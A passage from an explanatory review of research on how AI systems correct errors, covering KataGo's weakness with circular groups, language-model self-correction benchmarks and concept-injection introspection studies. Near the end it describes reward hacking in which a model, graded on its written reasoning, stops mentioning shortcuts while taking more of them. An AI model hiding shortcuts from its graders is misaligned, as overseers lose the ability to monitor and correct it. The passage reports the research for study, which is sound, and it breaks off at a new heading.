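The networks in these tests date from 2022 to 2024. Training to fix KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to the *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's training site. In the 2026 interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many possible combinations to cover by adding examples. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

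Ju, Wu and colleagues at Academia Sinica in Taiwan tried alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025). They started games from 24 openings that already contained rings and played each opening 30 times against the original adversary. Their mixed network lost 23.9% of the games, compared with 70.4% for a convolutional network trained on the same human games. This is a large improvement, but they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's 2023 repair had also looked good against the original adversary, before Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary.

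KataGo itself moved to transformers in August 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses the new network, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It does not mention circular groups. The older vision transformer also misjudged them, so the new design may not have fixed the problem.

### Whether a hand-written rule would solve it

Wang and colleagues had already used a hand-written rule successfully against a different attack. Their first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while it was behind. They added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The rule may have weakened KataGo slightly, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games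 against the unpatched one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. Equal players would rarely produce scores that low. When the researchers ran their attack again on the patched program, it exposed the weakness with circular groups.

A rule for rings would be harder to write. An ordinary program can easily count liberties correctly by listing each empty point once. KataGo's designers could give the network this count as an extra input, as they already do with hand-designed information about some other patterns. But the gift attack shows that a network may not use its inputs properly. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule, yet Wu found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in those positions.

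An exact count also isn't enough to determine who will win the fight, which depends on eyes, on liberties that two groups share, and sometimes on three or four groups at once. A rule that gave the correct result for every ring would have to work out the whole fight. A simpler rule could forbid KataGo to form rings, but this would rule out good moves and let an opponent exploit the restriction. Another could trigger a longer search when a ring is detected, but the original KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits.

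If someone wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from losing to rings without making it noticeably weaker, the rule would solve that problem, even though the network would still misjudge rings. But the rule would cover only rings, and its author would have to know about the weakness first. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before their adversary did.

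## Language models asked to recheck their own answers

A language model that rechecks its own answer gets no new information, unlike KataGo's search, which works out the consequences of particular moves. The same network just rereads the question along with its first attempt. In 2023 several teams nevertheless reported large gains from methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its answer and then revises it. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Huang, Chen and colleagues, found that rechecking without outside feedback usually lowered accuracy on reasoning problems. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier study in which prompting a model to criticise itself had worked on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale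 fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and on a few unusually suitable tasks.

### Where the early gains came from

Huang and colleagues first repeated two of the earlier methods in their original form. After each attempt, the procedure compared the answer with the correct one, and the model revised it only if it was wrong. The break rate was therefore zero, and accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, correcting 57% of its errors. But someone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model, and even a random new guess on a multiple-choice question is sometimes right.

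The researchers then took the correct answers away and let each model decide whether to keep its own.

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one recheck | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | School maths | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
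| GPT-4 Turbo | Common sense | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell by half when it was asked to review its answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so the request pushes the model to switch to another option. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect. None brought accuracy up to the level of the first answers.

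Some of the other reported gains came from comparisons with weak baselines. Self-Refine had raised scores on a constrained writing task from 44 to 67, but its revision prompt explained the task more fully than its first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller explanation in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate scored 83.0% on school maths with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

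Later results were mixed. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, averaged results over several models and about 100 questions per test. Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on school maths and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Reflexion without its outside tools lowered accuracy on school maths by 18.8 points. The GPQA gain looks inflated, because the models started at only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing on the test's usual four-option format. A poor first prompt may explain the low starting score, as it did in Self-Refine's writing task.

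### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use that knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these causes by putting the same wrong answer to the same question either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects only the user's error must have had the knowledge to correct its own.

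Let *p*(own) be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and *p*(user) the share when the error is in the user's message. The self-correction blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − *p*(own) / *p*(user)

A model's blind spot is 0% if it corrects its own errors as often as the user's, and 100% if it corrects only the user's. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, corrected 99.7% of users' errors on trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own replies. Its blind spot on those questions was 57%.

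The benchmark has three parts: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made. Tsui tested 14 open models that their developers had not trained to write long reasoning. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. It shrank by 89.3% when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
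|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

According to Tsui, one word can have this much effect because ordinary training examples almost never show a writer changing course. A model trained on such polished answers seldom starts a correction, but it can often finish one that someone else has started. In five widely used collections of ordinary examples, the typical example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "however". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

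Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" is always an appropriate prompt. Because no answer starts out right, the benchmark can't be used to measure the break rate. Yang and colleagues found that instructions to look for mistakes led models to correct more wrong answers but also to break more right ones, which is some reason to expect that "Wait" would break right answers too.

Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On school maths, the share of errors it corrected in its own replies rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself. The blind-spot formula slightly overstates this improvement, because the share of users' errors the model corrected on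 these problems also fell, from 65.2% to 55.6%. If that share had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

### Making a model's own text look like someone else's

To find out how the position of an error affects a model's internal state, Tsui recorded the hidden states of two small models at the last piece of each error. Tsui then subtracted the average state for users' errors from the average state for the models' own errors. The result, called a direction, is a list of numbers that describes how the two conditions differ. While a model was processing an error in its own reply, Tsui subtracted a multiple of this direction from the hidden state in one layer. This technique, called steering, pushes the state towards what it would have been if the user had made the error, without changing the text.

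With the strongest push, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 31.4% of its own school maths errors, up from 1.9%. A push of the same size in a random direction raised this only to 2.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's correction rate rose from 19.0% to 60.8%, compared with 19.2% for a random direction. Both models still corrected their own errors less often than the user's. Pushing harder did not always help. On trivial questions, Llama corrected 48.6% of its errors with a moderate push but only 27.3% with the strongest one.

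The experiment shows that the model's internal record of whose text it is reading affects whether it corrects an error. The experiment can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, because an error in the user's message is also in an earlier turn of the conversation. Adding "Wait" also triggered corrections but hardly moved the hidden state along the direction that represents whose text it is, so a correction doesn't always depend on a shift in that direction.

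Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar test on agents but measured how often the agent explicitly named and rejected a wrong claim. They took a claim from the agent's own reasoning and repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory. Rejections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the change was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. Final answers did not improve correspondingly, because the agents had often worked out the right answer without openly rejecting the claim. An explicit rejection is still more useful to someone reading the agent's log than an unchallenged claim.

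*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes a practical version of the same idea, in which a model reviews its work in a new session that presents the work as outside material. The proposal relies on the blind spot, but the study did not measure whether a new session removes it.

### Errors a model can't correct in any position

The 64.5% figure covers errors that someone supplied to the model. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the kind of question.

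Qwen2.5 7B corrected 57.6% of the real language-model errors on the harder maths problems when they appeared in the user's message, but only 6.4% of its own maths errors presented in the same way. The gap is partly due to difficulty, since its own errors included olympiad problems, but it still corrected only 12.5% when the hardest sets were excluded. A model's own mistakes are concentrated on problems it lacks the knowledge to solve, and presenting those mistakes as the user's does not give it that knowledge.

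Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many errors a model has the knowledge to correct, because a model may fail to correct a user's error for other reasons. All three models were also small. But if the figures are close to typical, much of the problem is a lack of knowledge rather than attention. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a perfect reminder fixes 10.8% of its errors. By the break-even condition, the reminder would lower accuracy if it made the model change more than 1.2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

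Stronger models may make fewer easily corrected errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the study in which weaker models corrected more of their errors, also had each model classify its mistakes. GPT-3.5 attributed 62% of its errors to calculation, while DeepSeek attributed 77% of its errors to misreading the problem or faulty logic. Three rounds of rechecking raised the share of errors corrected from 27% to 68% for GPT-3.5, but only from 17% to 20% for DeepSeek. This fits the difference in error types, because redoing a calculation often removes a slip, whereas someone who has misread a question will probably misread it again. However, the evidence is weak because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and the models may have mislabelled their mistakes.

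### Reasoning models mostly confirm their first answers

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or on the output of other models trained this way. These models often write "wait" without prompting, and Tsui found that their blind spot was small or even negative. With long reasoning turned off, Qwen3 14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own replies. Turning it on raised the rate to 84.3%, and adding "Wait" with it off raised the rate to 86.8%.

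If reasoning models can correct inserted errors, they might also correct their own. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for such corrections in the output of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 solutions per model. They used another language model to find every place where a solution stated a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with about 94% of its findings. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

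More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the last. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The high rate of confirmation is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems. A model whose first answer is right 80% of the time ought to confirm it in at least 80% of cases, and a model that restates its answer five times adds several confirmations for each possible correction. The gain in accuracy from first answer to final answer is a better measure of reflection. Qwen3 8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time and its final ones 84.7%, so reflection removed a net 19% of its errors. For the other seven models, it removed between 7% and 17%. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3 8B stop at its first answer, it wrote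 30% less but lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what reasoning models do after reaching a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers by double-checking, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Both models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning.

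The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the reasoning off just after the error and gave the model instructions and examples that asked it to find the cause, consider alternatives and change its approach. This fixed 43 of the 62 (69%), which is a high rate, but the test again contained only wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 87% of the competition problems in the same study. At that accuracy, fixing 69% of wrong answers improves the overall score only if the same prompt spoils fewer than about 10% of right ones.

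### When a second solution does more harm than good

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, do report both fixes and breaks. They compared a reasoning model's first solution to each problem with the later solutions in the same output, on competition maths (AIME 2025) and science questions (GPQA Diamond). Their percentages exclude problems where the first and later solutions were both right. The last column below is the fix rate, calculated from the previous two columns.

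| Test | Model | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3 8B | 15.5% | 79.1% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Maths | Qwen3 32B | 13.0% | 79.9% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Maths | Llama 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 18.8% | 75.4% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Science | Qwen3 8B | 14.4% | 82.7% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Science | Qwen3 32B | 14.1% | 82.8% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
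| Science | Llama 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 21.2% | 77.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

When the first solution was wrong, later solutions failed to correct it 92% to 99% of the time. Jiang and colleagues give this figure as 75% to 83%, but their percentages also count problems on which the first solution was right.

Later solutions broke more answers than they fixed for every model on both tests, so always taking the later solution would lower accuracy, however many problems the table leaves out. The size of the loss depends on the break rate, which can't be calculated without a starting accuracy. Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B's first answers on the same maths competition were right 67.9% of the time.

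In 1,000 attempts, 679 first answers would be right and 321 wrong. The 321 make up 84.5% of the cases in the table's first row, so that row would cover 380 attempts. Later solutions would fix 21 of these and break 59. The fix rate is 6.4% and the break rate 8.7%, a ratio of about 0.7. Breaking even at this starting accuracy requires a ratio of 2.1, so accuracy would fall to 64.1%.

Yet Kang and colleagues saw the same model's accuracy on this test rise to 70.8%. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues compared the model's first and second solutions, while Kang and colleagues compared its first answer with the one it finally submitted. A model that writes a worse second solution can still submit the first. If this explains the difference, the model chose between its answers better than it would have by always taking the latest one.

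Self-correction also did badly in a task with less to reason about. In *RiskCueBench* (2026), models watched the early part of a video and predicted whether something dangerous would follow. Self-correction was associated with a fall in accuracy of 15 to 26 percentage points. Sometimes the model kept a mistaken reading of the scene, and sometimes it replaced a sound judgement with speculation. Further reasoning could not give it information the video had not yet shown. Models may also reconsider more often when a video is confusing, so some of the fall could reflect harder cases.

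### Whether training can teach self-correction

Most of these negative results come from models not trained specifically to revise their answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods that train models to do so. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several turns to teach a model to revise as well as to answer. S²R trains a model to check and correct its work, with feedback on both the final outcome and the steps towards it. Yang and colleagues' training on right and wrong first answers made models better at keeping the right ones and correcting the wrong ones, which also suggests that models can learn to revise.

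Tsui's results on a larger model support the same conclusion. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 600,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The original Llama model had a blind spot of 69% on school maths. After this training, the model corrected 91.6% of the errors in its own replies, slightly more than the 88.9% it corrected in users' messages.

Kang and colleagues found much less improvement with errors the models had made themselves. They compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers became 7.7 percentage points more accurate in the smaller model and 4.6 points in the larger one. Reflection after the first answer added only another 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

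They also tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct, and found that the examples made no real difference to either model. They built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems. The share of solutions in which the writer gave a wrong answer and later corrected it ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time when trained on no such solutions, and 5.3% of the time when trained only on them. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate went from 4.1% to 3.6%.

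This way of counting misses some self-correction. If a model makes a slip in its third line and notices it in its fifth, before stating a final answer, the correction counts towards a better first try. Qwen3 8B wrote about 70% of its reasoning before its first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come from better self-correction during that reasoning. This would also explain how models that rarely overturn a finished answer can be so good at correcting the errors Tsui inserted.

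Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on these earlier corrections in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They used GPT-5 to label steps throughout the reasoning of several models, separating rechecks, which verify an earlier result, from rethinks, which change the approach. About 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. If the rest caught errors, a solution with 20 rechecks would still contain one to three corrections.

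Rechecks also made up only about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps in Qwen3 8B's output. Long and colleagues built a system to suppress unnecessary rechecks but not rethinks, which they consider crucial for getting off a wrong path. It compared each new recheck with records of similar past ones and told the model to move on if the past ones had rarely found an error. This shortened the output by up to 20.3% at about the same accuracy. Many rechecks were evidently unnecessary, but the experiment does not measure how much the rethinks contributed to accuracy.

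The reasoning models in these studies mostly date from 2025, and the earlier results on prompting come from even older models. Newer models may well do better. Chen, Wu and colleagues already found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2 than in DeepSeek-R1. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models from October 2026, compared each model's explanation of an error with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and found that the explanation may not match them. A model's convincing account of where it went wrong is therefore not good evidence that it will get the next case right.

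## Language models asked to report their own internal states

A model's explanation of its answer would be more useful to a corrector if it drew on the computation that produced the answer, but a fluent explanation is not evidence that it does. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

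A model trained on people's written descriptions of addition can repeat the usual description without any information about its own hidden states. People do something similar when they explain a choice by citing plausible causes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models misdescribe how they calculate and often make up claims about themselves. But a model that sometimes invents its reports could still have some access to its internal states at other times.

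### Putting a concept into the hidden states

To tell whether a model's report is accurate, a researcher has to know the internal state it describes. Lindsey solved this by putting a known state into the model, a method called concept injection. It is a form of steering, which Tsui used to make a model treat its own errors more like a user's errors.

Lindsey first recorded a Claude model's hidden states at the end of a request such as "Tell me about bread". Subtracting the average for other words left a direction that represents bread, and Lindsey repeated this for 50 random words. A message then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, Lindsey added a multiple of the direction to the hidden states in one layer:

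*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *v* is the direction for the concept, and *α* is the strength of the injection. Lindsey added nothing to *h* in control trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

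In one odd failure, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean remained calm. Weak injections usually produced no report, while very strong ones made the injected concept dominate the reply or made the reply nonsensical.

The model did much worse when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without telling it what to look for. The share of yes answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of recognising the injected concept. This is a problem for error correction because real errors occur without anyone telling the model what to look for.

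### Four tests of a genuine report

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. Two are that the model's report must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the internal state had been different. If a model calls itself a neural network because it was trained to say so, the report is accurate but not grounded.

The third criterion is that the state must influence the report internally, rather than through the model's own output. A model fails this criterion if it concludes that something is wrong by reading back its own strange text, as any reader could. Finally, the model must register a fact about its state before putting it into words. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model may write "I am thinking about love" without recognising anything about its state.

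Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly. The experimenter knows the right answer, the control trials show whether the report depends on the injection, and the model has to say it detects something before it writes the word. Lindsey concedes that the evidence for the fourth is indirect. A stronger tendency to write "bread" wouldn't by itself lead the model to answer yes when asked whether something is unusual, so the model seems to need a further step.

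Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can monitor its own decisions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the direction representing "bread" to the hidden states preceding the inserted word, Claude tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

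The model apparently compares its output with its earlier hidden states to judge whether the output was intended. This comparison would catch a word someone else had inserted, but it would judge an error already present in the hidden states as intended.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

When a direction for a concept such as bread is added to a model's activations, the model may correctly report the injection and correctly name the concept for different reasons. The added direction makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model could name the concept without any self-knowledge. Nothing about bread makes the model more likely to report an injection, so it is less likely to pass the detection test by accident.

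*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. There were no false alarms, but Qwen's 30 control trials were too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

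When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and it named the wrong one, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced guesses related to it. Wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones came as late as word 43 on average. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess, and that continued injection sometimes makes the guess right by pushing the model towards the concept.

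Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) by looking inside Gemma 3 27B. They found internal features, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, each responding to a different kind of disturbance. These features suppress the gates, which allows the model to report that it noticed something.

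Blocking the injection's effect on the most important gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Macar and colleagues tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. The same intervention reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detection and naming rely on largely different mechanisms.

There is also some evidence that models retain information about an injected concept. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's later guesses carried 0.61 bits of information about which one, and 1.05 bits after it had read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect guesses would carry 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common. Lederman and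 Mahowald object that this doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to say its name.

### Whether the injection just makes models say yes

An injection could also make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But a weak push towards yes might change the answer to an unfamiliar question about injected thoughts without changing the answer to an easy factual question.

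Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured how far injections shifted Llama 3.1 8B towards answering "yes". They subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", which gave −3.96 before any injection. The strongest injection in the first layer raised this difference by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes were almost identical, with a correlation of .999.

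A shift towards "yes" explains all of Llama's apparent ability to detect injected concepts, but this result may not hold for larger models. Even after the strongest injection, Llama's average score favoured "no" by 0.77. Its 97.3% accuracy in that condition was measured by counting any movement towards "yes" as a detection, whereas Lindsey counted only explicit claims that also named the concept.

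Hahami and colleagues then gave Llama a task in which a tendency to say yes would not help. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. Llama chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept in later layers. Llama has some usable information about the injection, but it might just be picking the sentence that stands out, without representing anything about its own state, so the test doesn't show whether Llama meets Lindsey's fourth criterion.

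Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls than Lindsey. They asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate at which it reported injections into itself at such layers, so a bias towards yes explains only part of the effect in Qwen.

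Macar and colleagues give a different argument that bias isn't the full explanation. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered a report. A single "yes" direction in the hidden states can't explain this, because pushing the opposite way should make a "yes" less likely. One direction did, however, account for about 31% of the variation in how easily the model detected different concepts. The gates also seem to respond to negative answers in general, so the mechanism may not be specific to questions about internal states.

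Training appears to create much of a model's ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one. A second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, did not gain this ability from training on good examples alone. The ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

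### Predicting a decision is different from explaining it

Other tests ask models about their own behaviour without altering their hidden states. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had models predict a particular word of their own reply, or the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't produce the reply first. In two other tasks, they had to identify which wording of a question had led to a given reply, and to recover a secret word from clues they had written. On average, a model did better than other models at these tasks when they concerned its own behaviour.

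Naphade and colleagues call this policy introspection and distinguish it from mechanistic introspection, which is knowledge of the computation inside the network. They did not test mechanistic introspection, and describe it as very limited even in large models. The distinction matters for correction because a model may predict its choice accurately by starting the same computation that will later produce the choice. If so, the prediction will contain any error in that choice and give no warning of it.

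Models can sometimes report broader tendencies in their own behaviour, which would help a corrector. Macar and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code said that the code it wrote was insecure, though it hadn't been trained to say so. A developer could act on that statement by checking all of the model's code, but couldn't tell from it which lines are unsafe.

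### Training models to give better reports

Several experiments suggest that models have more access to their internal states than their ordinary answers show. In an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a Qwen model reported only 0.3% of injected concepts by default, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection, which weakened towards the output. When the model was given a document about introspection, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

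Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught Gemma to deny having internal states, so they removed the direction in its hidden states that drives refusals. Gemma then detected 63.8% of fairly weak injections, up from 10.8%. It both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

They also trained a single vector, added to one layer at all times, on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. Because such a small change worked so well, they think it mainly made the model more willing to report what it could already detect. Rivera and Africa, whose work they describe, trained models more extensively and reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, but that training also weakened the models' refusals.

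Reports of injected concepts don't explain ordinary decisions. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closer to explaining them in *Self-interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately, and further training improved its reports, including those about decisions it had not learned in the experiment. Nisbett and Bellows also compared reported influences with actual ones, using the job applicant's file, but here the researchers had set the true weights themselves.

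In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features represent, what changing a hidden state does, and which parts of the input affected an answer. They used the results of existing network-analysis tools as the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. Researchers at MIT have proposed developing this kind of training into a field called introspective interpretability. If the analysis is faulty, a model trained to match it will learn to repeat the faults.

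### Whether better reports have reduced errors

None of these experiments measured whether a model's reports about itself led to fewer wrong decisions. That would require measuring the fix rate and break rate of corrections guided by the reports. Detecting an injected concept does not show that a model can detect its own errors, because a researcher adds the injection from outside, whereas most errors come from the network working as its training shaped it.

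Even if real errors were as noticeable as injections, the detection rates suggest that such a monitor would either raise mostly false alarms or miss most errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 decisions contain an error. Gemma without its refusal direction would flag about 64 of them, along with about 723 of the 9,900 decisions without errors, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. The ordinary model would raise hardly any false alarms, but it would flag only about 11 of the 100 errors.

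Macar and colleagues recommend treating a model's reports about itself as an extra signal rather than as authoritative where safety is at stake. That seems right on this evidence. To reveal its bias, the loan model from *Biases in the Blind Spot* would have needed to report that an applicant's religion had affected its decision, and nobody has yet shown that a model can reliably volunteer such a report.

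### Grading what a model says about its reasons

Developers can also change a model's stated reasons directly, sometimes by mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model may find a shortcut that earns a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the grading also depends on the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them. Google looked for this effect in an existing training run whose grading process had access to the reasoning.

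*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging progress by the model's language would have seen a large improvement, even though shortcuts had become more common and grading the reasoning had removed much of the evidence of them.

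This was a single small run, so it can't show how large the effect would usually be, and it did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grading process, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline.

The damage may not always be so clear. OpenAI once graded written reasoning by accident and presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

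Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) several times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The article warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident. Misleading reasoning could also pass to the next model if developers start that model's training with the earlier model's reasoning.

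## Reading a model's hidden states to catch and repair its errors

A corrector with access to a model's hidden states can check them for signs of an error, usually with a probe, instead of relying on the model's self-reports. Probes detect some kinds of error very well, but researchers have had much less success in using that detection to improve answers.

### How a probe works

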